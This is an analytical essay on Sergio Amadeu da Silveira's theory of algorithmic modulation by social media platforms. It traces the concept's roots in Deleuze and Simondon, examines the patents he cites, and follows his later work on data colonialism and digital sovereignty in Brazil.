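# Sergio Amadeu da Silveira on Algorithmic Modulation in "A sociedade de controle"

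## Where the idea of modulation came from, 1960s to 2017

Joyce Souza, Rodolfo Avelino and Sergio Amadeu da Silveira edited *A sociedade de controle* ("The Society of Control"), a Portuguese-language collection on power in digital networks that the São Paulo publisher Hedra published in 2018. In his chapter, *A noção de modulação e os sistemas algorítmicos* ("The notion of modulation and algorithmic systems"), Silveira argues that platforms such as Facebook and YouTube steer opinion and behaviour by controlling which content each user sees, without having to write any of it. He thinks "modulation" describes this better than "manipulation", which he reserves for influence through messages and narratives.

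Silveira is a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, in Greater São Paulo. He is a long-standing advocate of free software (programs that anyone may study, change and share) and a former member of Brazil's Internet Steering Committee. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2010), he ran the city of São Paulo's electronic government from 2001 to 2003 and then, until 2005, headed the federal institute responsible for the root of Brazil's system of digital certificates. It also lists papers from 2009 and 2010 with "society of control" in their titles, so he had been using the phrase for most of a decade when the book appeared.

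The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze used the term "modulation" in a short 1990 essay. He took it from Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology who wrote about it in the 1950s and 1960s. Silveira credits both men but says he will stay out of the philosophical debate, and he lists only one text by Simondon, an eighteen-page English translation in the journal *Deleuze Studies*. His chapter therefore omits much of what the word meant to its earlier users, some of which bears on whether his argument works.

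### Moulds, and a cast that keeps changing

Deleuze began from the disciplinary society, Michel Foucault's name for a society that forms people inside enclosed institutions. Deleuze's *Postscript on the Societies of Control* opens with a summary of Foucault, who placed this society in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with its height at the start of the twentieth. A person moves from the family to school, then to the barracks and the factory, with spells in hospital and possibly in prison. Each place has its own rules, and everyone starts from zero there. The factory is the clearest example of the method. It gathers people together, gives each one a position, and divides up the day so that the group produces more than its members could separately. *Modulação além do controle* (Salviano and Vicentin, 2022), which traces the idea of modulation from Simondon to Silveira, adds that these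 institutions also punish whoever does not fit the pattern.

The *Postscript* appeared in the magazine *L'Autre Journal* in May 1990 and grew out of Deleuze's seminar on Foucault four years earlier. Deleuze thought that discipline had been in crisis since the Second World War and that a society of control, in which power adjusts continuously in open spaces, was replacing it. An enclosure, he wrote, is a mould that gives a fixed shape to whatever passes through it and then releases it. Control is a modulation, "a self-deforming cast" that changes from one moment to the next, or a sieve whose mesh varies from point to point.

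Deleuze's clearest example is pay. The factory kept output as high and wages as low as it could, and it treated its workers as one body, which made it easier for the boss to watch them and for a union to mobilise them. The corporation sets each salary separately and continually adjusts it through challenges, contests and merit schemes, which makes colleagues rivals. In education, likewise, perpetual training replaces schooling that ends, and continuous control replaces the examination. Deleuze says that "one is never finished with anything" under control, whereas people under discipline were always starting again.

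Disciplinary institutions identified a person by a signature, which marks out the individual, and by a number, which gives that individual's place in a mass. Societies of control instead use codes, which grant or refuse access like passwords. Deleuze borrows his co-author Félix Guattari's example of a city where residents carry an electronic card that raises barriers in the street, but may fail on a given day or between certain hours. The computer that tracks where everyone is matters more than the barrier. Deleuze calls people in such a system "dividuals", or divisible sets of data, rather than individuals, and says the masses they once formed have become samples, data and markets.

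Silveira draws most on what Deleuze wrote about marketing. Deleuze argued that capitalism in the rich countries had moved from producing goods to selling them, that marketing had become the "soul" of the corporation, and that the market now served as an instrument of social control. This control, he wrote, works over short periods with fast turnover but continues without end, and it holds people through debt rather than physical confinement.

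Deleuze makes this argument in about 2,400 words. He gives no data, calls his cases "very small examples" and proposes a programme of research, all before the public had access to the web. He also declines to say which order is harsher. He writes that neighbourhood clinics and day care could at first bring new freedom, but could also take part in control as severe as any confinement. Later writers have treated the essay's ideas as more certain than he did. Salviano and Vicentin complain that modulation is now an obligatory reference in research on algorithms, used to explain other things but rarely explained itself.

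### Clay, valves and crystals

Simondon developed his idea of modulation by rejecting Aristotle's hylomorphism, which treats a thing as a form plus the matter that receives it. In this view, a brick is clay given the shape of a mould. Simondon made his argument in a thesis he submitted in 1958, according to the *Radical Philosophy* review *About time*. Part of the thesis became a book in 1964, and Taylor Adkins posted an English version of the opening chapter in 2007 as *Simondon and the Physico-Biological Genesis of the Individual*.

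Simondon points out that wet sand put in a brick mould comes out as a heap of sand. Clay works because somebody has dried, crushed, sifted and kneaded it until pressure passes evenly through it, and because somebody has built the mould to open cleanly and dusted it so that the clay will not stick. When the worker presses the clay in, the push travels through it and the clay spreads until the walls stop it. The walls do almost no work themselves but limit an energy that comes from elsewhere, and the clay takes its own shape within those limits. Anyone who sees only what enters and leaves the workshop will miss this process. Simondon suspected that the distinction between form and matter began with such an onlooker, a master who used "form" for what he had in his head and "matter" for whatever he ordered his slaves to handle.

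Simondon then compares the brick with an electronic valve. Clay settles in a few seconds, after which the worker takes the mould away. A cloud of electrons has so little inertia that it settles in billionths of a second, so an engineer can keep altering the "mould", which here is a voltage, and the current will follow. He therefore writes that "to modulate is to mold in a continuous and perpetually variable way". Deleuze and Guattari quoted this in a note to *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), though they credited it to a different book of his, so there is little doubt where the *Postscript* got its image. For Simondon, a mould is a modulator that stops, and a rolling mill falls somewhere between the two, so all three perform one operation for different lengths of time. Deleuze turned the two ends of that scale into two periods of history, a much larger claim that Simondon's technical examples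 cannot support.

Simondon had also linked modulation to power himself. In a 1962 lecture, available in Portuguese as *A amplificação nos processos de informação* ("Amplification in information processes"), he asked how a weak signal can have a strong effect. This requires a receiver that already holds energy and lacks only a trigger, a condition physicists call metastable. The effect then depends on where the energy is and how the signal reaches it.

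Simondon's worked example of modulation was the triode, the three-electrode valve used in old radios and amplifiers. One electrode, the cathode, is hot and gives off electrons. A power supply holds another, the anode, at a positive voltage, which pulls the electrons across and drives a current through a device such as a motor. The third electrode is a wire grid between them, close to the cathode, and the incoming signal changes its voltage. The electrons have barely picked up speed when they reach the grid, so a small voltage change there affects the current as much as a far larger change at the anode. If the ratio is twenty to one, a one-volt change on the grid has the same effect as a twenty-volt change at the anode. The energy that turns the motor still comes from the power supply. Simondon describes the input as a variable insulator between source and load, which neither adds nor removes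 energy but controls how much gets through from moment to moment.

For the signal to push the current up as well as down, the engineer must first hold the grid at a steady negative voltage at least as large as the signal's peaks, which has the drawback of keeping the valve well below full power. Simondon thought social norms work in a similar way. They give the members of a group a scale in advance for judging each new proposal as positive or negative, and seldom order a particular act at a particular moment. He called modulation "a victory of the old over the new" and the model of control and authority in social life.

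Transduction, in the same lecture, has no separate power supply and no fixed point of control. Drop a seed crystal of a few molecules into a supersaturated solution and each layer that forms triggers the next, until the crystal weighs perhaps several kilograms and the solution has no energy left to give. Fire crosses a forest in this way, from tree to tree. So does a rumour among frightened or hopeful people, and it can do better than an announcement with radio and a mass-circulation press behind it. Every element passes the change on by changing itself, and afterwards it needs time to recover, whereas a valve is always ready for the next signal. In a footnote Simondon applies the contrast to colonial rule. A conqueror who imposes his own law and institutions modulates the conquered society and leaves much of its energy unused, and that energy can later feed the movements that bring independence,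 which spread by transduction. (He had a further category, organisation, for processes that combine the two.)

The valve is a fairly good analogy for platforms, although Silveira's chapter never makes the comparison. Users supply the posts and the attention, and the ranking system adds no content but affects how much of the users' content reaches each person. Transduction is harder to fit into his account. Salviano and Vicentin observe that a campaign can design a message to go viral and still not know whether it will, because each recipient has to care enough to send it on. If we explain online opinion only through the valve, we will attribute to the platform effects that people had on one another.

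### Hui's objection

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology, noticed that Deleuze had changed his view of modulation. In his earlier work, Deleuze valued modulation as a flexible way of thinking that could resist rigid moulds, and he used it against Aristotle's form and matter and Kant's fixed categories. In the *Postscript*, he uses the same word for the new form of domination. In *Modulation after Control*, Hui (2015) asks whether the society of control is then Deleuze's own philosophy come true.

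He returns to Simondon's lecture to find an alternative to control. He argues that societies of control are one possible result of modulation, and that modulation can also help people resist the loss of individuality these societies cause. His closing example comes from work on alternative social networks. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in Blue Labyrinths' *The Politics of Modulation* (2021), he expects philosophy to help develop new types of modulation.

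Hui also holds that Simondon's technical account gives "control" a wider meaning than surveillance. This seems right, and it matters for everything Silveira later says about data. A grid controls a current without observing its electrons. Similarly, a platform could reorder everyone's feed by a single rule without using profiles, or record everything its users do without changing their feeds. Watching people and modulating what they see are separate activities, so a further argument is needed to show why a company would combine them.

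### The market in personal data

Silveira's argument for joining them was economic. He first made it with Avelino and Souza, his later co-editors, in *A privacidade e o mercado de dados pessoais* (2016) ("Privacy and the market in personal data"), where they divide the trade into four layers. In the first, platforms, websites, search engines, city sensors and phone masts collect and store data. In the second, the data are processed and mined. In the third, analysts sort people into samples according to their profiles, the records of traits and habits that firms keep on each user. In the fourth, modulation, firms use this sorting to narrow the options each person sees. Here they quote Deleuze on dividuals. He had written that masses were turning into samples and markets, and by their account Google and Facebook sell samples.

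They also report that advertising brought in over 90 per cent of Google's revenue, and that its share of Facebook's revenue rose from 84 per cent in 2012 to 92 per cent in 2014. In 2011 Facebook earned $4.34 per user, while the credit-data firm Experian earned $6.42 per record. When Facebook prepared to sell shares in 2012, it valued itself at a little over $100 billion for 900 million users, or about $111 each. Advertisers clearly pay for access to people who have been sorted, but revenue figures cannot establish whether the advertisements change what those people do.

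In 2017 Silveira turned the scheme into a book, *Tudo sobre tod@s*, which also came out in English that year as *Everything about Every@ne*. According to Martínez, Damasceno and Macedo's (2019) review, *Privacidade e redes digitais*, the book's main argument is that the information society has transformed the capitalist market. The third chapter closely ties the growth of the data market to the decline of privacy. Silveira points to a double standard in companies that tell their users privacy is out of date but insist on secrecy for their own technology and business. An everyday example of users giving up privacy for a service is an app that will not install without access to their contacts, location, camera and microphone.

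The fourth chapter returns to the four layers, and the fifth deals with modulation. Silveira uses Pokémon Go, the augmented-reality phone game, to show how play can serve the data market. He writes that modulation succeeds only if the firm has precisely analysed the people it wants to modulate, which is why he ties it so closely to surveillance. Modulation can act on people's existing decisions and needs or create new wants. He expected that predictive technology would one day go further and influence what people come to regard as indispensable.

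## What Silveira argued in 2018

Silveira sets the philosophy aside and describes, as a sociologist, what platforms do. He treats modulation as a basic tool of communication in the current, neoliberal phase of capitalism. The São Paulo journal *Paulus* reprinted the chapter in 2019 with minor wording changes.

### Influence without a message

According to early twentieth-century theories of manipulation, a well-made message could act like a magic bullet and make the masses adopt an opinion. Later theories were subtler. In Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's agenda-setting theory, for example, press coverage may not determine what people conclude, but it still leads them to think about some subjects and not others. Silveira groups these theories together because, in his reading, they all locate influence in the production of discourse, especially narratives.

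Silveira argued that although users write the posts and make the videos on Facebook and YouTube, the owners decide how the content is organised and whom it reaches. The owners don't need to write anything, because they can find a suitable text or image among those already posted and send it to the group on which it will have the desired effect. Theories that look for influence only in messages therefore fit these platforms badly. They imply that influence is spread among the users and that the owners have little of it, which Silveira thinks is completely wrong.

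He also contrasts the internet, which has no centre, with the closed, centralised services built on top of it. Before the internet there were few channels, so public attention gathered around a few producers. Now almost anyone can produce content, but attention has gathered again around the companies that distribute it. In 2017, 78 per cent of Brazilian internet users over the age of ten used social networks. Users can join or leave a platform, but its managers can change the terms on which users interact. Silveira explains this power with the sociologist Manuel Castells's idea that control in a networked world belongs to whoever can program the networks and connect them to one another.

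Agenda-setting fits awkwardly in his first group, because an editor who puts one story on the front page and drops another is controlling what readers see, often with copy that a news agency wrote. Selection is therefore much older than platforms. Platforms added a separate selection for each reader, which they keep revising based on what that reader does. Silveira's case is stronger when put this way, and it no longer depends on the premise that platforms write nothing. That premise was already doubtful in 2018. Later in the chapter, he complains of robots that read people's most intimate emails and suggest replies, in which case the company is writing the message.

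### Shortening the world

Silveira calls the main technique *encurtamento do mundo*, the "shortening of the world". To modulate people, a platform has to reduce their field of vision and offer them a few things to look at. It usually leaves them a choice of paths, unless an advertising agency, an institution or a corporation has paid for a particular result. The software picks out keywords, detects feelings and arranges the display so that users are comfortable and open to the advertisements that follow.

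The activist Eli Pariser had warned in 2011 that platforms enclose people in "filter bubbles" with others like themselves. Silveira prefers the term "samples", because platforms filter and organise these groups to suit advertisers. His term shifts attention from the group's members to whoever assembled it. Members of a sample need to share a trait that advertisers will pay to target, but they need not know one another or agree about anything.

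Some shortening of what users see is unavoidable. Facebook had more than two billion users in 2018, and no one could read everything they posted, so even a feed in date order would hide nearly all of it. The important questions are who chooses the criteria for selecting posts and whether that choice changes anyone.

Silveira makes two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that platforms control what people see, which company documents and observation of how a feed behaves can largely establish. The second is that this control changes what people think and do, and showing that requires comparing people who saw different things. Silveira combines the two when he writes that attention and money have concentrated in the platforms because they can modulate perceptions and behaviour on an unprecedented scale. But the concentration of money doesn't by itself show that platforms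 change behaviour, because advertisers would also pay to reach people who were already about to buy.

### Four steps and a frightened typist

Silveira divides modulation into four steps:

1. Identify the person and get to know them precisely.
2. Build their profile.
3. Set up ways of following them every day, constantly and if possible everywhere.
4. Act on them so as to lead their behaviour or opinion.

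In the third step, the platform keeps the profile up to date by recording which links people open, how long they stay on each page, and which comments they delete.

Genaro and Denani (2021) describe platform modulation differently, using four mechanisms from David Savat: recognising patterns, anticipating activity, organising opposites (work that feels like a game, entertainment that feels like a duty) and programming flows, as in a social media feed. They argue that the individual matters less to modulation than to discipline, because modulation works by predicting patterns. If they are right, Silveira's first step requires too much. A platform may only need to know what people who behaved like a given user did next, which is easier than knowing the user.

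Silveira illustrates his steps with a Samsung patent, US 9,928,462, for a device that infers its owner's mood. As Lee (2014) explains in *Apparatus And Method For Determining User's Mental State*, the phone would record data such as typing speed, corrections, movement, light and place while someone types a message. In Lee's example, the person types 23 characters a minute, presses backspace three times and uses five special signs. The phone shakes ten times, the light averages 150 lux and the location has the value 3, the code for "road" (home is 1 and the workplace 2). The software classifies the emotion as "fright", with 74 per cent confidence.

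The software learns to recognise fright from the user's own reports. After a message, the phone shows a row of emoticons, the user picks one, and the software stores the answer with the typing data. Once there are enough examples, a standard method such as a decision tree finds which measurements go with which moods. Lee offers the fright case as an illustration and reports no trial, so the 74 per cent doesn't measure how often such a phone would be right.

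Silveira uses the patent to show how a company could build a profile and follow a person. He undersells his example by quoting the abstract, which ends once the phone has determined the mood. Lee goes on to explain that the phone might then change its colours and font, recommend music, games or films, inform a friend or a medical team, or display "Cheer up!" to someone who is sad. Patents end in numbered claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing. In the granted version, *Apparatus and method for determining user's mental state*, every independent claim includes "predetermined measures" based on the mood, so the patent also covers a rather mild version of the fourth step. Suggesting a song to a sad person is much weaker than leading their opinions, and Lee has no evidence that the song would help.

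### A stranger named Johnson

A better example appears in the slides of a November 2018 talk, *Internet, democracia e eleições* ("Internet, democracy and elections"), where Silveira (2018) translates a passage about a social network user with fewer than five friends. The user searches for "Johnson" while at an event with two Johnsons, one a friend and the other a stranger. The friend would normally come first in the results, since the user is probably looking for him. But to get the user to add more friends, the network ranks the stranger above the friend.

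The text of the slides gives neither the owner nor the number of the patent. The passage comes from US 8,909,637, which belongs to Facebook. Patterson, Johnson and Tseng (2014), in *Context-based ranking of search results*, filed the application in June 2011 and obtained the patent in December 2014. (One of the inventors is himself a Johnson, which may explain the name.)

Patterson and colleagues describe a ranking score that can combine how well a result matches the query, how close it is to the user socially, and a "boosting coefficient". The less a user has used a feature that Facebook wants to promote, the larger the boost for results connected with it. The first claim bases this boost on "a business objective of the social-networking system". In one example, someone who searches for "cafe" finds an online game called Cafe Mystery near the top. The system can repeat this kind of boost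 until the user knows the feature or has acquired the habit, and then stop. Among the factors a search tool may consider, they also list whether the network wishes to "train or guide the user toward certain search results or behaviors".

This supports Silveira's first claim much better than the Samsung patent does. It concerns the order in which a platform shows things, and the inventors state a commercial motive for departing from their best guess about what the user wants. It fits the shortening of the world less well, because the user sees a stranger whom an ordinary ranking would have put lower. Steering can evidently widen someone's view as well as narrow it, so a test that looked only for narrowing would miss cases like this one. On the second claim, Patterson and colleagues write that the boost is made "in the hopes that" people will use the feature more, but they do not report whether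 anybody did.

### What patents can prove

Silveira turned to patents because platforms keep their algorithms secret, whereas a patent is public and has to describe an invention, if only in general terms. He acknowledges that companies register patents not only to use them, but also to block a technology that is still under research or to use against rivals, and that many patents never lead to a product. In BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Filed A Patent To Calculate Your Future Location*, a Facebook spokesperson similarly says in the company's defence that it often seeks patents for technology it never implements. This claim suits Facebook, but it is consistent with Silveira's caveat. A patent shows what a company thought worth owning, but we need another source to learn whether the company built it.

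Silveira also writes that 5,162 patents, granted or pending, are considered similar to Samsung's, and he gives the shares held by twelve companies, which add up to about 35 per cent. He says in a footnote that the information came from a Google patent search. The figure therefore counts the patents that a search engine returned as similar. It does not measure how many of these inventions detect a mood or how many act on one.

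Silveira then lists five more patents and says their names are enough to give an idea of their purpose, which is untrue for two of them. He counts Apple's *Unified tracking data management* (Falkenburg, Adler et al., 2014) as confirming his definition of modulation, but it describes a privacy tool. The tool shows people which websites have stored tracking data on their device and lets them delete the data and block further tracking in one go. If anything, the patent is evidence of a company helping its customers resist his third step.

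Silveira gets the Yahoo title wrong in a different way, giving it in Portuguese as a system "to keep the user context-sensitive", which sounds sinister. The public record of the application cuts the title off after "user", but the full title, which he prints correctly in his bibliography, ends in "user groups". *System and method for maintaining context sensitive user groups* (Dumpeti, Moeller and colleagues, 2013) describes an invention that shows people which of their contacts are relevant to the topic of the web page they are viewing.

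The remaining three do bear on his argument. In *Predicting the future state of a mobile device user*, Facebook's software predicts where people will be and how reachable they are, then selects information to push to their phones as they travel. Bosworth and Murphy (2012), in *Identify Experts and Influencers in a Social Network*, look for users whose involvement makes an item spread faster, so that advertisers and others can use them. Here users influence one another and the platform finds the right person, which is rather different from controlling a display.

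The closest match to all four steps is a patent application from a small firm called Pudding. In *Personality-based and mood-base provisioning of advertisements*, Maislos, Maislos and Arbel (2008) propose to analyse people's voice conversations, infer traits such as whether a speaker is impulsive or passive, and choose advertisements accordingly. Their claims also cover setting the offered price according to the speaker's personality. The application does not show that anyone ran such a service.

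Reading patents is a reasonable way to study secretive companies, and the Johnson passage shows how much a single patent can reveal about a company's intentions. Counting patents or judging them by title is much less reliable.

### Competition, consent and resistance

Silveira argues that companies do this because they have to compete. He follows Michel Foucault, and more recently Pierre Dardot and Christian Laval, in treating neoliberalism as a way of thinking that makes market competition the model for the whole of life. A firm that does not know its potential customers in depth will lose to one that does, so every firm needs personal data and a means of acting on it, and platforms supply both. As people organise their days around these services, they come to depend on them, and the data accumulate.

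This explains why firms would watch people in order to steer them. It cannot show that they succeed, since rivals may keep spending on methods of doubtful value if each is afraid to stop first. Silveira also makes the bolder claim that neoliberal thought operates in digital networks to dissolve any collective action that follows a logic other than competition, but he gives no example.

He expects little from data-protection law. Silveira accepts that only such laws and the right to privacy can limit the market in personal data, and he notes that firms in other industries, afraid of the American and Chinese giants, have joined digital-rights activists in asking for them. But the laws generally rest on the user's informed consent, and people who need a service can seldom refuse its terms. The platforms are also too large, and their free services too popular, for a law to reverse the model suddenly.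 He conveys their size by setting the combined 2016 revenue of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, $469.3 billion, against Brazil's GDP, of which it would be 26 per cent. (The comparison is loose, because GDP counts only value added.)

Silveira objects to consent as a safeguard, which leaves room for rules that forbid a practice whether or not anyone has agreed to it. Another reason to doubt consent, which he does not give, is that it governs the collection of data, while modulation as he defines it concerns display. People who handed over no data would still see a feed that someone else had arranged. In the talk, he went beyond data law, calling for regulation of the "algorithmised" public sphere and asking how Brazil could make private foreign platforms respect its constitution and the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's basic internet law.

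Silveira ends the chapter by discussing resistance. He writes that movements opposed to the system, some of them working towards a post-capitalist order, operate on the same networks and platforms. In his view, they have not overcome the logic of capital, but they resist its supremacy. He names none of these movements, but their existence matters to the theory because they would have had trouble forming on the platforms if platforms could steer everyone as thoroughly as some of his sentences suggest.

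### Two objections from Salviano and Vicentin

Salviano and Vicentin accept that managing flows is the core of algorithmic modulation, but they deny that content and distribution are fully separate. A message's content affects which users the software shows it to. The means of distribution also shaped the narrative in mass media, which wrote for an imagined average person because they were broadcasting to everybody.

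Silveira can accept most of this. In his account, software already detects keywords and feelings before selecting what to show, so content is something the platform sorts. He can still distinguish manipulation from modulation by separating the person who composes a message from the company that decides who receives it. That distinction blurs in microtargeting, where different groups receive different messages according to their profiles. Silveira considers microtargeting far more efficient than mass propaganda, and it is one of his main reasons for thinking platforms are powerful. In his terms, an advertiser who writes ten versions of a message for ten samples is both manipulating and modulating, and any effect could come from the wording, the selection or both.

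Salviano and Vicentin also object to Silveira's picture of people. They point out that the magic-bullet theory borrowed from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains conduct by stimulus and response. They see something similar in algorithmic modulation, in which people are understood through records of their online behaviour, with the aim of changing that behaviour. They find the same influence in Shoshana Zuboff, who had talked with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner as a student and whose account of "surveillance capitalism" Silveira adopts. They argue that if people merely respond to stimuli, politics becomes only a contest to reach the most users, and what a message means to the people who receive it is ignored.

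Silveira does more than describe the companies' behaviourism, since he says in his own voice that platforms succeed in modulating perceptions and behaviour. To support that claim, he would need to explain how people interpret what they see and why some of them ignore it, but the chapter explains neither. A firm can still profit from a crude theory of human beings if it influences a small fraction of a very large number of them. Salviano and Vicentin themselves quote Bruno, Bentes and Faltay, three Brazilian researchers who wrote in 2019 that errors in these methods do not mean an absence of effects. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the methods have effects.

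## The rest of the book and Silveira's later work, 2018 to 2026

Silveira wrote one of the six chapters in *A sociedade de controle*. The other five authors also write about modulation, and two of them address whether the methods work and what people can do about them, questions Silveira left open. In *Somos redes*, the anthropologist Andressa Lidicy Morais Lima (2023) goes through the 2021 printing chapter by chapter.

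### Bodies and minds

João Francisco Cassino opens the book by comparing Deleuzian modulation, algorithmic modulation and media manipulation. In his summary, discipline needs an authority that acts on bodies, even through physical punishment, until people internalise the required behaviour. Control is subtler and works at a distance, "penetrating brains and forging minds". He connects control with how companies manage attention, drawing on agenda-setting and on the philosopher Maurizio Lazzarato's idea that companies create worlds for their customers. Silveira groups agenda-setting with the older theories of manipulation, so the two chapters distinguish manipulation from modulation differently.

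Morais Lima objects that Cassino separates the mind from the body. She points out that the brain is part of the body, and that people who go online also move objects, fix their eyes on a screen, touch keys and listen. She prefers to treat control as a continuation of discipline, in which technical objects still mould the body. She makes this point in passing, but it seems right. The phone in Samsung's patent would have inferred fright partly from typing and shaking, and Guattari's electronic card controlled which streets a person could enter. Cassino's own account of discipline also involves the mind, since punishment was supposed to make people internalise a behaviour.

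Cínthia Monteiro's chapter on biopolitics (Foucault's term for power over the life of populations) and social psychology has an example that fits Cassino's contrast even less well. She uses Hui to describe a form of control that people absorb into their identity and that companies can keep altering to suit the market. Because nobody gives an explicit order, users readily come to think of themselves as entrepreneurs, even as their work becomes less secure. But she also discusses software that sorts people by their facial features and can place them in prejudiced categories. She warns that this could expose people from marginalised groups to persecution and physical abuse.

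### Evidence and resistance

Débora Machado's chapter on social media is the closest to Silveira's. She describes an algorithm as a coded procedure that turns input data into a desired output, and argues that on a commercial platform the desired output is one that makes money. She therefore asks researchers to study the software together with the company, its market and its users.

Carla Oliveira comes closer to providing the evidence that Silveira's chapter lacks. She writes about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Citing psychometric research, she argues that software can judge personality more accurately than people can and that mass digital persuasion is highly effective in a suitable context. Her political examples are Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, including the Cambridge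 Analytica scandal. But being able to judge someone's personality doesn't mean being able to change their vote, and campaigns that used profiles may have won for other reasons.

Mariella Mian ends the book by asking whether resistance exists in societies of control. Silveira had given no examples, but Mian points to small acts of online disobedience since the 1990s and to cyberactivism. She accepts Lazzarato's view that networks offer people ready-made worlds that feel like freedom but leave them no room to make their own, but she thinks people keep some capacity to act, even if they use it timidly. She also treats exclusion from the internet as a human rights problem, which is odd after five chapters on the harm that being connected can do.

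Morais Lima welcomes this as a change from the "shadow of control and surveillance" over the rest of the book. In her fieldwork on urban squatters in Fortaleza and on feminist and anti-racist advocacy in Bahia, she had seen activists use digital networks to organise. These cases count against Silveira's stronger claims, though a platform could steer most people slightly and still be useful to its opponents.

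### WhatsApp and the 2018 election

Jair Bolsonaro won Brazil's presidential election at the end of October 2018. In his talk a few days later, Silveira said the promise of a democratising internet was at risk. He said Brazil now had an "automated public sphere" that depended on personal data and was vulnerable to modulation. He attributed the disinformation mainly to groups and political forces with an interest in hate speech.

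He listed private group communication, bulk messaging tools, data mining, and "modulation and microtargeting" among the things that happened on WhatsApp. In his view, the messages not only spread false stories but also discredited debate based on argument, glorified dogma, confused opinion with fact, and left people disoriented.

WhatsApp is a poor example of modulation as Silveira had defined it. In 2018 it had no ranked feed, and people saw messages because somebody sent them to them or to their group. The campaigners wrote the messages and chose the recipients, which in his terms is manipulation with microtargeting. Recipients then forwarded the messages, which spread much as Simondon's fire crosses a forest. If "modulation" covers this as well, it covers nearly all targeted communication, and the contrast with manipulation is no longer useful.

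An interview with Silveira for the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 9* (2026) suggests a better argument for the platform's influence. Most poor Brazilians, he said, have prepaid phones and buy 20, 30 or 50 reais of credit at a time. Facebook, which owns WhatsApp, made deals with phone companies so that using the app would not consume this credit. He was explaining why WhatsApp was in a position to dominate payments in Brazil, and he did not connect the point with elections. But under such a deal, a person can receive a false story for free and must pay to open a newspaper's website and check it. The price difference alone would shorten that person's world quite effectively, without any profile or ranking.

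Silveira ended the talk with his call for regulation, and also called for a democratic culture and ethical communication. Rules about ranking might have helped on Facebook or YouTube, but they would have done little about bulk messages on WhatsApp, where the obvious targets for regulation are the sending tools and whoever pays for them.

The following year, Silveira (2019) returned to ranking in *Democracia e os códigos invisíveis*, a short e-book also published in English as *Democracy and invisible codes*. He examines how algorithms mediate and modulate public opinion, and titles one chapter with the pair "freedom of speech and freedom of viewing". The pairing fits his 2018 argument, because if anyone may post but the platform decides whom each post reaches, a guarantee of free speech protects people's freedom to post but not their freedom to see what others post.

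Freedom of viewing is harder to turn into a right. It could mean that users may know the rule that ranks posts or choose a different one, though it cannot mean seeing everything. Either option would be a more precise demand than regulation of the public sphere in general, and would not require proof that the existing rule has changed anyone's opinions.

### From steering people to extracting their data

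By 2021 Silveira was writing less about what platforms show people and more about where people's data go. That year Cassino, Souza and Silveira published *Colonialismo de dados* ("Data Colonialism"), with chapters by researchers from the graduate programme and laboratory where Silveira works. They take the idea of data colonialism from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that extracting data from people and poorer countries continues colonial relations by other means. The book's first page gives the title as "Data Colonialism and Algorithmic Modulation", but the title page omits modulation.

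His own chapter begins with a contract that the São Paulo state court, the largest in Brazil, announced in February 2019. The court would put all its case files on Microsoft's cloud for 1.32 billion reais, with no competitive tender. The National Council of Justice stopped the deal, mainly because Brazilian courts were supposed to be developing a common system. Silveira was struck that no newspaper, columnist or legislator had asked whether an American company should hold the legal records of millions of Brazilians, and he calls this a "non-question".

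He explains the silence by "coloniality", the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for relations of power and habits of thought that outlast colonial rule. Officials assume that good technology comes from abroad. Under neoliberal doctrine, they should also buy the best service at the lowest price, so learning to build one looks like a waste of money. Brazil's education ministry reasoned this way when it moved its university admissions system, including applicants' family incomes and exam marks, to Microsoft's cloud. The system served 1.8 million students, and the ministry expected the move to save about 22 million reais over five years.

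Modulation plays only a small part in this argument. Silveira mentions the "socially modulating" effects of mass data collection, which he thinks differ between rich and poor countries, but he does not develop the idea. He also leaves out the four steps, from identifying a person to leading their behaviour. He repeats that Facebook distributes posts by rules designed to make money, and that the order of search results reflects human decisions. These points were central to his theory in 2018, but here they support the more modest claim that platforms are not neutral.

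Silveira also describes a different use for the data. In his 2018 account companies want data to know and steer people, whereas in 2021 he treats it mainly as raw material for machine learning. Brazil exports this raw material and then buys it back as finished systems. He still draws on Simondon, but for a different concept, "technical alienation", which he defines as active ignorance of how people create, develop and use technologies.

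This argument no longer depends on showing that anyone's behaviour has changed. Brazil could lose by handing over its court files even if nobody ever used them to influence a litigant. But the argument now needs economic evidence that Silveira doesn't supply, above all that Brazilian institutions could have built comparable systems at a reasonable cost, and that the country would have gained more than it saved. He calls data colonialism a hypothesis in his title and ends by asking for research.

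In the same book, Machado keeps modulation at the centre. She had followed Silveira in studying patents, with a 2019 master's dissertation on Facebook's. She argues that platforms use databases as colonial powers used maps, to control distant populations. One such database is Facebook's Social Graph, which links users to their actions and to the objects of those actions. Facebook wants the same profit everywhere, but the path to it differs for people in different places, so the company needs a great deal of data about each group. Machado uses colonial relations to explain how platforms obtain the data and modulation to explain what they do with it. She joins the two theories more neatly than Silveira does, but she still has to show that modulation steers users.

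Silveira moved further away in a later essay, *Neocolonialismo ou imperialismo de dados*, where he objects that Couldry and Mejias describe data extraction as if it affected all societies alike. He says data go from south to north, never from the United States or Europe to Brazil. His main example is SouGov, an app for more than a million federal employees and pensioners. Its terms of use said that IBM would store what people typed in the help chat to train its AI system, Watson. Here the company collects conversations to improve a product and does not need to profile the people who typed them.

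That essay lists "modulation" among the things platforms do with data, after collection, storage, processing and analysis, so platforms are modulating data rather than people, as they were in 2018. The wording may be careless, but it shows how little the argument now depends on the concept.

### Sovereignty and artificial intelligence

Silveira's remedy is digital sovereignty, the ability of a country and its communities to decide which digital technologies they develop and how they use them. In an article for the website Outras Palavras, Silveira (2023) listed proposals from a letter that about 600 researchers and activists had addressed to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva during the 2022 election campaign. They wanted a shared infrastructure for university data, AI tools built on it, and data centres run with states, cities and universities. They also wanted government teams to explore new technologies,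 guided by "technodiversity", the idea that different cultures can develop technology in different directions. Lula won, but according to Silveira, the new government had adopted none of the proposals by September 2023.

Modulation still appears in his recent work on AI, but only as a minor theme. In a chapter on data centres in *Estudos sociopolíticos da Inteligência Artificial* (Iasulaitis and Silveira, 2025), he and Avelino say that companies began collecting data partly to find out what could "concentrate and modulate" attention. The rest of their argument is about who controls the inputs to machine learning.

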